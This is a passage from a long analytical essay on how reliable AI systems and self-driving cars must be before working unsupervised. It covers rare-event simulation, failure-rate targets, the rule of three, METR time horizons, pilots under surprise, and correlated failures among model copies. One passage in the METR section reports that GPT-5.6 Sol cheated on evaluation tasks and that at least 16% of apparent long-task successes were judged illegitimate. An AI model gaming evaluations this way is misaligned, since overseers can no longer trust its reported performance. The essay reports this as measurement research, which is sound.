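The theorem also has limits that matter for driving. It assumes the agent knows what has changed, whereas a car would first have to find out. It doesn't cover changes that add entirely new variables to the environment. It also applies only to decisions that don't affect the environment, and a car's manoeuvres affect other traffic, although Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended. The theorem shows what a system would need to get past the ceiling, but not whether current training methods provide it.

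### Simulating rare events

Developers can also create rare situations instead of waiting for them. O'Kelly et al. (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-Event Simulation*, estimated the accident rate of a simulated car on a highway. They deliberately oversampled dangerous cases and corrected the estimate for it, which took 2 to 20 times less simulation than ordinary random sampling. The estimate still depended on their model of normal traffic, so it would leave out any danger that the model didn't include.

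Koopman objected that simulation tests only what somebody has thought of. His blog post *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that developers took to Australia. Its software judged how far away animals were by assuming their feet were on the ground, which doesn't work for a hopping kangaroo. A billion simulated miles without kangaroos would not have exposed the mistake.

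Newer simulators weaken this objection because they draw on far more than one company's driving. Waymo built its simulator on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a very large and varied set of videos, and adapted it to produce the camera and laser data its cars use. It can generate a tornado, an elephant or a flooded cul-de-sac, including situations the fleet has never met. But someone still has to choose which situations to simulate, and the car still has to learn the right response. Waymo showed a simulated flood in February 2026, and two months later a real flood swept away one of its cars.

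A simulator can also have the same gaps as its training data. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two programs, Vista and GEM, that generate video of what will happen if a car follows a given path. The researchers gave each program the view half a second before the crash in each of 100 real dashcam recordings. Vista generated a crash in 9 scenes and GEM in 12. In the others, a van crossing the car's path might vanish, or the car might slow down even though its given path did not include slowing down. The usual driving datasets contain almost no crashes, because the drivers who record them nearly always avoid crashing.

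The researchers then trained a new model on both routine driving and accident videos. It generated the crash in 86 of the 100 scenes, and a false crash in 8% of uneventful clips from the same collection. They also tested it on recordings made from a real van as a pedestrian dummy crossed the road. Once the dummy had begun to cross, a planner using the new model chose to brake every time, while one using Vista did so only 30% of the time. The test included only six runs of one type of danger. The results suggest that a system may still need to see crashes to anticipate them, but can learn from other people's crashes. This matters for the ceiling because human drivers cover vastly more miles than any test fleet.

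Koopman expects generated data to help with some unfamiliar combinations but probably not to be enough. There is no good measure yet of how much it helps. The survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that a generator steered towards dangerous situations may produce implausible ones, so a system could improve on the synthetic cases without becoming safer on the road. It also finds no standard way to measure what share of rare situations a synthetic dataset covers.

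Mobileye's method tries to turn single failures into families of similar ones automatically. A software agent called Meteor examines a failure and proposes a general description of it, such as that the car overlooks pedestrians when something hides their legs or head. It then searches millions of hours of driving for similar scenes, generates more if it finds too few, and checks whether the failure recurs. If it does, the developers train on the whole group. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conclude that the tail is "enumerable once you have the right semantic tools". This seems premature, because Meteor starts from failures on the training data and so has no starting point for a family with no member in that data, though it can make other families much larger.

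### Telling a heavy tail from a thin one

A fleet operator could learn a good deal about the rare situations its vehicles encounter, but it would need to log every surprise with the date and mileage. It would also need to decide in advance how to sort surprises into kinds. Otherwise, engineers could make it look as if there were fewer kinds of rare situations by lumping cases together afterward.

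Ben-Hamou and colleagues show that, for a power-law tail, α can be estimated by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of kinds seen. If a log contains 400 kinds and 200 of them have occurred exactly once, α is about 0.5, and their formula predicts about 166 new kinds by the time the log has doubled in size. If 360 have occurred exactly once, α is about 0.9 and the prediction is about 346. The operator can then collect the additional data and check the prediction. Koopman's second world, which has a finite number of equally rare kinds, would also give a value near 1 at first. The difference would show only when the same kinds began to recur in large numbers.

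Repairs complicate the count, because once developers fix how the software handles a kind of situation, that kind no longer appears as a failure. They could keep an old version of the software and run it on new recordings, so that the standard for a surprise stays the same. To learn how large the families of related situations are, they could also hold back some related cases from each repair and test whether the repair works on them. Comparing the share of new kinds in the same city from year to year would give some idea of how fast changes in the world are creating new kinds of rare situations.

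*Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* suggests tracking how often new edge cases turn up, but warns that a million miles without a new one doesn't mean that none are left. Finding the next one may just have become too expensive.

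## How reliable a system must be, and how that can be shown

The operator of an AI system needs to know how low its failure rate must be before the system can work unsupervised, and how much evidence would show that the rate is that low. Older industries have had to answer both questions.

### Required failure rates

Rabanser and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. This target applies separately to each type of catastrophic failure. Regulators originally assumed that an airliner has about 100 such types, which adds up to one catastrophic failure per ten million flight hours.

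IEC 61508, the international standard for industrial safety equipment, has four safety integrity levels. To meet the highest, equipment that runs continuously must average less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. Equipment that is needed only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown system, must fail less than once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

Road traffic is less strict. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, use a 2013 figure for American drivers of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At an average of 30 mph, that is one death in about three million hours. (The average driver may not be the right standard for a machine.)

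Most of the work that people delegate to AI agents has lower stakes, and a break-even rule gives the required rate. Suppose a review costs c and catches every failure, while an uncaught failure costs L. Leaving a class of tasks unreviewed pays only if

p × L < c

where p is the chance of failure per task, in familiar and unfamiliar cases together. If a review costs $10 and a failure costs $1,000, p must be below 1%. If a failure costs $10 million, p must be below one in a million.

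If reviewers catch only a fraction d of failures, a review prevents an expected loss of p × d × L, and the threshold for p rises to c/(d × L). If they miss half the failures, the $10 review in the first example is worth dropping at any failure rate below 2%. The threshold rises because the review is worth less, not because the agent is safer. The best choice may be not to delegate the task at all, which the rule doesn't consider. The rule also sets one policy for a whole class of tasks, whereas a system that can recognise its harder cases could send only those for review.

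### How much testing a claim needs

Suppose an agent completes n tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 failure-free tasks, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million.

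*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) applied the same reasoning to cars. Human drivers have a death rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars cause no more deaths per mile, a fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's cars have now driven nearly 200 million driverless miles, which is the same order of magnitude.

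Even a safe car could easily fail this test. A car as safe as a human driver has a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. The chance is 22% for a car twice as safe and about 75% for one ten times as safe. After a single death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

Under the break-even rule, an operator who wants to stop reviewing an agent's tasks has to show that p is below c/L. Under the rule of three, this takes about 3L/c tasks without a failure. Reviewing each of those tasks at a cost of c costs about 3L in total, so the evidence costs about as much as three failures, whatever a single review costs. If a failure costs $1,000, the evidence costs about $3,000, which a company that delegates thousands of tasks will soon recover. If a failure costs $10 million, the company has to spend about $30 million, and spend it again whenever an update makes the old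 evidence obsolete.

To demonstrate aviation's level of one failure in a billion hours, a single machine would have to run for three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years, without failing. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain that someone who has watched a program run for t hours without failing, and knows nothing else about it, should give it roughly even odds of running for another t hours. A thousand hours without failure are therefore weak evidence about the next million.

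In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) argue that having several teams write the same program separately, with the machine following the majority, does not reduce the testing needed to show that a system is reliable enough. If each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours, and the failures are independent, two will fail in the same hour only about three times in 100 million hours. But separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and showing that their failures are independent would take as much testing as showing the whole system's reliability directly. The same problem arises when AI models check each other's work, especially if they learned from much the same data.

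### Evidence from before the test

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. A Bayesian analysis can include this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and then update it with the test results. But when a test produces no failures, the conclusion of the analysis depends heavily on the prior, and engineers seldom know enough to justify a complete one.

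Zhao and colleagues require much less. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, an engineer states only how confident they are that the car meets a design goal. The calculation then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least favourable answer.

In the main example, the goal is a car 100 times as safe as human drivers, and the company wants to show that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. If nobody dies during testing, then under the least favourable prior a car that meets the goal only just meets it, and a car that misses it is slightly worse than a human driver. An engineer who starts out 90% confident that the car meets the goal has odds of 9 to 1, and needs odds of 19 to 1 to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The test therefore has to roughly double the odds, which takes 69 million miles without a death instead of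 275 million. An engineer who starts out 10% confident has to raise the odds 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles.

By the same formula, the method requires fewer miles than RAND's only if the initial confidence is above about 50%. At 95%, it requires none. The case for safety then rests mostly on the initial confidence rather than the road test, so that confidence needs good evidence of its own. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car. These don't need machine learning, and engineers can verify them by conventional methods. For an office agent, a fixed rule that blocks payments above a set amount might serve the same purpose, but nothing comparable exists for the quality of the agent's judgment.

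Under the least favourable prior, a death during the test would raise the requirement for the 90% confident engineer from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The engineer allows that a car that meets the goal might kill someone only once in 10¹⁵ miles, so under this prior a death is very strong evidence that the car has missed its goal.

### When use differs from testing

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same and that the test cases come from the same mix as the cases it will meet in use. When both assumptions hold, a heavy tail makes the system hard to improve but doesn't invalidate the bound or make the failure rate harder to measure. In Koopman's imaginary world with 100,000 kinds of dangerous surprise, a billion representative miles give a good estimate of how often the car will meet one, even though they reveal only 1% of the kinds.

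A bound on the failure rate calculated from tests can be wrong if the mix of tasks changes in use. Suppose an agent completes 3,000 test tasks without a failure, which gives a calculated upper bound of one failure in a thousand. In use, 1% of its tasks are of a kind that the test left out, and it fails in 30% of those. Its real failure rate is then at least three in a thousand. Running 30 million more test tasks of the old kinds would lower the calculated bound but not the real rate.

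Software updates violate the other assumption. Zhao and colleagues tried to allow for them with software reliability growth models, which extrapolate from a falling failure rate. They fitted several such models to 51 months of data on disengagements, when a human driver took over from one of Waymo's test cars, and corrected the forecasts for the models' past errors. They consider the results useful for planning tests but warn against treating a fall in disengagements as proof of greater safety. As the software improves, drivers may trust it more and pay less attention, and so fail to take over when they should.

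### What the tests of agents can show

Rabanser and colleagues found that the reliability of AI agents had improved much less than their accuracy. They measure reliability with twelve metrics, grouped into four dimensions. The four consistency metrics compare the outcome, types of action, order of actions and cost of repeated runs. Robustness and predictability have three metrics each. The two safety metrics measure how often an agent breaks rules and how serious the violations are.

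The agents tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which the researchers attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a problem. Recent models were better calibrated. On the general-assistant tasks, however, they were no better than earlier ones at giving lower confidence to the runs that failed, and some of the newest were worse. An operator who wants to review only the doubtful cases needs confidence scores that distinguish failed runs from successful ones.

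The overall score excludes the two metrics for broken rules because a good average could hide a rare catastrophe. The newest models broke the fewest rules in the customer-service test. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations.

The study includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but stronger models have come out since. Its small size is a more lasting limitation. Even if an agent had completed all 165 assistant tasks, the rule of three would only put its failure rate below about 1.8%. A perfect score on the 26 customer-service tasks would be compatible with a failure rate of 11%. Running each task five times provides less evidence than testing five times as many tasks, because repeating one task doesn't show how the agent would do on others.

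There are only 26 customer-service tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50. Such errors matter more as agents improve. If 1% of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect agent will score 99%, and the test can't distinguish it from one that really fails 1% of tasks.

### Do errors compound?

AI systems seem to become less reliable as tasks get longer. In talks in 2023, the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that this is a basic flaw of language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose each token has a chance e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and later tokens cannot bring it back. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* applies the same arithmetic to agents and calculates that if each step succeeds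 95% of the time, a chain of 20 steps succeeds only 36% of the time.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion assumes that the agent can't correct its errors. Suppose it notices and repairs 90% of them. The effective error rate per step falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 90%. Over 1,000 steps, the chance is still below 1%, so repairing a fixed share of errors only delays the decline. But if the agent can check the finished work and revise it as often as necessary, as a proof checker allows in mathematics, success needn't decline with length. Longer outputs can also be more accurate, contrary to what the formula implies, as when models do better on a text question after reasoning for longer.

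### Half-lives and falling hazards

The best-known data on how fast success declines with task length come from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of a software task by how long it takes a human expert, then fits a curve to an agent's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures task difficulty rather than the agent's working time, since agents usually finish much faster than people.

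Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a simple model fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve. The model assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the time a person would need for the task. Its success rate therefore decays exponentially as tasks get longer, with the 50% horizon as its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of doing one day's work correctly would have a 25% chance of doing two days' work correctly.

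The horizon for any other success rate s is ln(s)/ln(0.5) times the half-life. It is about a third of the half-life for 80%, a seventh for 90%, 1/69 for 99% and 1/693 for 99.9%. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would therefore reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person less than nine minutes. When Ord wrote, horizons were doubling every seven months, so the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. Metavert gives a more recent doubling time of about 129 days, which would shorten the delay to just over two years.

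Ord thought the pattern suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks and that AI agents recover poorly from mistakes in any of them. People's success rate fell more slowly with task length than his model predicts. This may be because people recover better from mistakes, or because the data mix people of different ability.

Ord later changed his mind about the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. On this curve, the chance of success on a task of length t is exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ), where λ sets the time scale. If k is 1, this is Ord's original model. If k is below 1, the hazard (the chance of failing in the next minute) is highest at the start and falls as the task goes on.

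Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every agent, usually around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. So agents do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, but worse on short ones. With k at 0.6, the 99% horizon is only about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person about half a minute or less.

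Taking that figure literally would be a mistake. People in METR's early data had about a 50% success rate on tasks of an hour and a half, and the same formula with k at 0.37 would give them a 99% horizon of about a twentieth of a second. METR's own type of curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and, in Ord's example, gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord slightly favours the Weibull but concludes that nobody knows which curve is right.

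The hazard may also appear to fall because easy and hard tasks are mixed together. Agents fail early in tasks that are hard for their length, so the tasks they are still working on after an hour are mostly easier ones. The average hazard then falls even if the hazard within each task is constant.

In METR's tests, GPT-5's success rate varied widely between tasks of similar length. Its 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

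### METR's newest horizons

METR last added a model to its chart in May 2026. Metavert lists these values from METR's data file:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
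| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

The half-life model predicts a ratio of 3.1, and a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, whose hazard falls over time, predicts 6.6. The six ratios average about 6.3, which fits the Weibull curve much better.

Even the 80% horizon reflects a success rate far below what most unsupervised work requires. By the break-even rule, an operator whose system succeeds 80% of the time should skip a fully effective review only if the review costs more than a fifth of what a failure would. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Under the rule of three, showing 99% reliability at a single task length would take about 300 tasks without a failure, more than the 228 in METR's whole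 suite.

The trend is more certain than the individual values. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative, though she didn't take the exact figure literally. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

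The data are weakest for long tasks. When METR (2026) introduced the current suite, it had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Only five tasks take 16 hours or longer, and the 95% confidence interval for Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. The estimates also depend on choices in the analysis. A research note by METR (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

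In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that among METR's tasks, those that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take 2 minutes. METR had assumed that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, but Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relationship from the data. If their finding holds beyond METR's tasks, splitting a half-hour job into two-minute pieces would do little to make each piece more reliable, and the agent would have to get all fifteen right.

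Cheating makes the results even harder to interpret. According to Metavert, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and got a 50% horizon of about 11 hours if it counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. In an earlier review of tasks longer than eight hours, it had judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. In METR's next major update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the skills models need for AI research are growing fast, and that measuring those skills is becoming more difficult.

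Benchmark tasks also differ from the work people delegate. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam used horizons that other people had extrapolated from benchmark scores, so the extrapolation may account for part of the gap. But METR's tasks are self-contained and software can score them, while real jobs often depend on earlier conversations, other people and goals that no program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when their work was scored as a whole.

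## How people perform in unfamiliar situations

People also fail in unfamiliar situations, and training has never eliminated these failures. Most people still accept that surgeons and taxi drivers can work unsupervised, so the persistence of such failures doesn't seem to be enough to justify a ceiling on AI autonomy.

Whether this reply works depends on how often and in what ways people fail. Some of the best evidence comes from aviation, where pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators and investigators study the real ones.

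### Pilots and surprise

In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies that they rehearse regularly: an engine failure on take-off, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air too steeply. Each pilot faced each emergency both as training normally presents it and without warning. The pilots responded appropriately and similarly to the familiar versions, but their responses to the unexpected ones were less appropriate and varied widely. Casner and colleagues suggest that routine training gives pilots plenty of practice in responding to an emergency but little in recognising one. An AI model that has learned a shortcut has a similar weakness, because it relies on a cue that happens to be present in training.

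In *The Effect of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017), twenty airline pilots practised recovering from a stall in predictable scenarios. Each then had to recover from an expected stall and an unexpected one. Surprise made it significantly harder for them to follow the standard recovery steps they had just practised. A study on the website of EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, describes how startled pilots can abandon a well-learned procedure and do the first thing that comes to mind.

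Both experiments were small, and neither establishes how often pilots fail in the air. They also tested pilots only on familiar types of emergency in unfamiliar circumstances. An unfamiliar type of emergency would presumably be harder.

The crew of Air France flight 447 faced an unfamiliar situation on 1 June 2009, on the way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. According to the final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation board, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot switched itself off. The speed readings were wrong for about a minute at most, but a co-pilot pulled the nose up, and the plane climbed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, yet the crew never recognised the stall or attempted the standard recovery. The plane hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228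 people on board.

The co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The warning system also misled them. The warning stopped when the measured speed fell too low for the computers to accept as valid, and it started again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do.

Other crews had lost their speed readings to ice on earlier flights and kept control, so we can't use the accident to estimate how often pilots fail in this situation. But it does show that highly trained people can fail completely in a survivable situation.

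### New games for people and models

ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games built by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, allows a more direct comparison between people and AI models. The foundation describes the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains what these actions do or what counts as winning. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and the later levels of each game combine ideas from the earlier ones.

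The foundation scores each completed level by dividing the number of actions in the human baseline by the number the player took, then squaring the result. If the baseline is ten actions and a model takes 100, the model gets 1% for that level.

The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, which means that at least two of the roughly ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. Players succeeded in only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished one of the games, but only 2 of 14 finished another. Players had one attempt at each game, with about 20 minutes to play and a $5 reward for finishing. Half of the unsuccessful attempts in the foundation's testing lasted less than six minutes, so many of these players probably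 gave up.

In March 2026 the best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 99.9%. In one of its runs, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. ARC Prize's *Results* page for November lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%.

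Scores depend heavily on the software around the model. Astra scored 99.9% in a set-up that preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long histories, but 62.7% in the standard set-up, where the model keeps only the notes it writes. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives standard scores of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) had already reported that an earlier model's score tripled with the same kind of memory. Some failures that looked like an inability to cope with novelty were therefore caused by forgetting. People remember their earlier moves without special software, so the set-up with memory seems fairer for comparing models with people.

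The March scores were not a lasting ceiling, as models had passed them by September, but the November scores are weaker evidence that models now handle novelty in general. ARC Prize points out that the games, unlike much of the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals. The games also change only when the player moves, and a mistake wastes only a few moves. Developers may have trained their models on similar games. ARC Prize believes this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier versions of the test. It now tests models on 55 private games that it deliberately made unlike the public ones, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. By the rule of three, even a model with a perfect run on 55 games could have a failure rate of about 5%.

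Results on ordinary work are weaker. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

### Noticing that something is odd

A person's failure rate doesn't capture everything that makes people useful in unfamiliar situations. Drivers who see something strange ahead usually slow down before they know what it is, and a junior doctor can call a senior one. In the risk formula, these habits lower f, the chance of failing in an unfamiliar case, or raise d, the chance of catching the failure in time.

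Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgment, while Gary Klein studied the skill of firefighters and other experts. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain regular patterns, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Firefighters often meet both conditions, but people who make long-range political forecasts do not. They also agreed that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is reliable, because people can feel just as sure when neither condition holds.

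In an unfamiliar situation, the expert has had no chance to learn the pattern. Experience can still help, because someone who knows what normal looks like may sense that something is different. But Kahneman and Klein warn that professionals skilled at some parts of their job may not know where their skill ends. The pilots in Casner's experiment had the most trouble with this. On flight 447, the co-pilots knew something was badly wrong and called the captain back from his rest break, but he didn't identify the stall either.

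Asking for help works best when there is time to wait for an answer and the second person knows or sees something the first doesn't. Some AI systems can also stop and ask, as Waymo's car did at the school bus in Austin. People may well be better at asking for help in many jobs, but that is a difference in f and d, which researchers can measure.

### When every copy fails together

Two people who do the same job often make different mistakes because they have had different lives, whereas a company may run thousands of copies of the same model, all with the same blind spots. The average failure rate doesn't show this difference.

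Suppose 1,000 operators face the same unusual event, such as a citywide power cut, and each has a 0.001 chance of failing. The table compares independent operators, identical copies, and a mixed group in which a tenth of each operator's risk comes from a weakness they all share.

| Operators | Average number of failures per event | Chance that nobody fails | Chance that all 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
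| Independent | 1 | 37% | 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰ |
| Mixed | 1 | 41% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Identical copies | 1 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 |

If every failure does the same amount of harm, the expected harm is the same in all three cases. The identical copies even have far more events without any failure. Correlation matters when failures make each other worse. If the emergency services can handle ten failures at once, independent operators will overwhelm them about once in 100 million events, and identical copies will do so once in 1,000.

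Correlation also weakens checking. If one operator misses a problem once in 1,000 events, adding an independent reviewer with the same miss rate means both miss it only about once in a million. An identical copy would miss the same problems as the first operator, so its review would leave the rate at once in 1,000.

Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that events affecting hundreds of cars at once could invalidate safety forecasts that treat crashes as random and independent. Their examples include a power cut that disables traffic lights, an overloaded phone network and a faulty software update. Human drivers would face the same power cut, but they would be unlikely to all make the same mistake.

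Real people and real copies are both less extreme than those in the example. People with the same training share some weaknesses, and the mixed group shows that even a small shared weakness accounts for nearly all the risk of everyone failing together. The wide variation among Casner's surprised pilots suggests that their errors were partly independent, though two pilots in one cockpit look at the same misleading instruments. Copies of a language model don't always give the same answer. Many of the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested succeeded on some attempts at a task and failed on others. Copies of a driving system are usually on different streets, where they meet different events.

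Copies also have an advantage, because a company can correct a whole fleet with a single update, while one driver's near miss doesn't teach other drivers. But a faulty update can break the whole fleet.

When many copies of a model work at once, an operator's comparison has to include both the averages and the worst event that could affect all the copies together. Using several different models or limiting how many copies act at the same time can reduce the risk of such an event.

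### Which person is the standard

Whether a model is "as good as a human" can depend on whether it is compared with the average person, an attentive person, an expert, or a person with good tools. On ARC-AGI-3, a model that finished half the public games would beat the average attempt by a member of the public but fall well short of the people who finished. The foundation changed its baseline from the second-best player on each level to the median player because a single lucky run could set too strict a standard.

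The difficulty is greater with cars. Koopman and Widen point out that the average American car is about 12 years old and lacks many modern safety features, and that some people drive drunk or in snow. A new robotaxi in good weather has an easier job. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous types of road as on the safest, even before accounting for differences between drivers.

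They also describe a misleading comparison they call a risk subsidy. Suppose a company adds automatic emergency braking to a car and then adds a computer driver that is worse than a person would be with the same brakes. The car may still have fewer crashes than the national average, but only because of the brakes.

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman considers a different standard, that a car should drive as well as a typical 18-year-old. No car that met it would be worse than a driver whom the law already allows on the road. But if every car in a city drove at that level, the city would be more dangerous than it is now, because most drivers today are older and safer, and today's 18-year-olds improve within a few years.

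When deciding whether to delegate work to an AI system, the most useful comparison is usually with whoever or whatever would otherwise do the work. A rested expert is too high a standard if the alternative is a tired night-shift worker, and an unaided doctor is too low a standard if the alternative is a doctor advised by the same system. Where nobody would otherwise do the work, as in a region without a specialist, a system may be worth using even if it is worse than a competent person would be.

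### Is a better average enough?

Koopman and Widen accept that a driverless car should cause no more harm overall than human drivers in comparable conditions, but they don't consider this sufficient. They also want the car not to shift risk onto vulnerable people or drive in ways that would count as negligent in a person. It should follow the industry's safety standards, have no specific dangerous features of the kind regulators act on, and raise no serious fairness problems.

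Koopman's essay defends this view with a thought experiment. Suppose driverless cars replaced all others in the United States and cut road deaths from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim was a child hit on a marked school crossing by a speeding car that had run a red light. Koopman thinks the public would reject this, and reasonably so. Instead of a single total, Koopman proposes a set of minimum requirements that a car must meet in full, so that improvement in one can't make up for failure in another.

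The obvious objection is that 30,000 more people would die each year if regulators refused the cars until they met every requirement, and those people have as strong a claim to protection as the children. In 2017, Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation argued for allowing driverless cars on the road once they are modestly safer than human drivers, with 10% safer as the best-known figure. Human driving also harms some people more than others, and nobody had to approve that in advance. Part of Koopman's case is about what the public will accept, which may differ from what would be best.

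It can also be impossible to show that a car meets the requirement that no group faces a higher risk. If a car is exactly as safe as a human driver for everyone, chance alone will make about half of all groups appear worse off in the data. Someone has to decide which groups count and how large a difference matters.

Still, Koopman's example poses a real dilemma only if the repair would take a long time or make the car worse in other ways. If every death has the same cause, the company knows exactly what to repair, and letting the cars keep running red lights would be negligent however many lives they saved elsewhere. Regulators could allow the cars but require a prompt repair, or keep them away from schools until they are repaired.

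Koopman and Widen's more practical argument is that a new fleet needs years to demonstrate a lower death rate, but violations such as running red lights or passing stopped school buses show up much sooner. Early in a system's use, these violations may therefore be better evidence of its safety than its average death rate.

### A relative ceiling

Comparing the system with people makes the ceiling relative. In the simplest case, an operator can justify delegating a task when the risk per task is lower with the system than with a person, after allowing for copies of the system that fail together. Every factor in the risk formula can differ between the two, since a situation that is unfamiliar to a model may be routine for a person, and vice versa.

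A system that fails in a fifth of unfamiliar cases can therefore still be the better choice if the people who would otherwise do the work fail in a third, and the two are equally good at catching failures. But if those people get better tools or training, relying on them becomes less risky, and a system that was good enough last year may no longer be.

Even a system that outperforms a person may not be reliable enough to work alone. Airlines put two pilots in the cockpit, and banks require a second signature on large payments, because one competent person isn't reliable enough for those stakes. If a model is slightly better than one pilot, that justifies using it alongside another pilot, but doesn't yet show that it can replace both.

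## Restricting systems to familiar conditions

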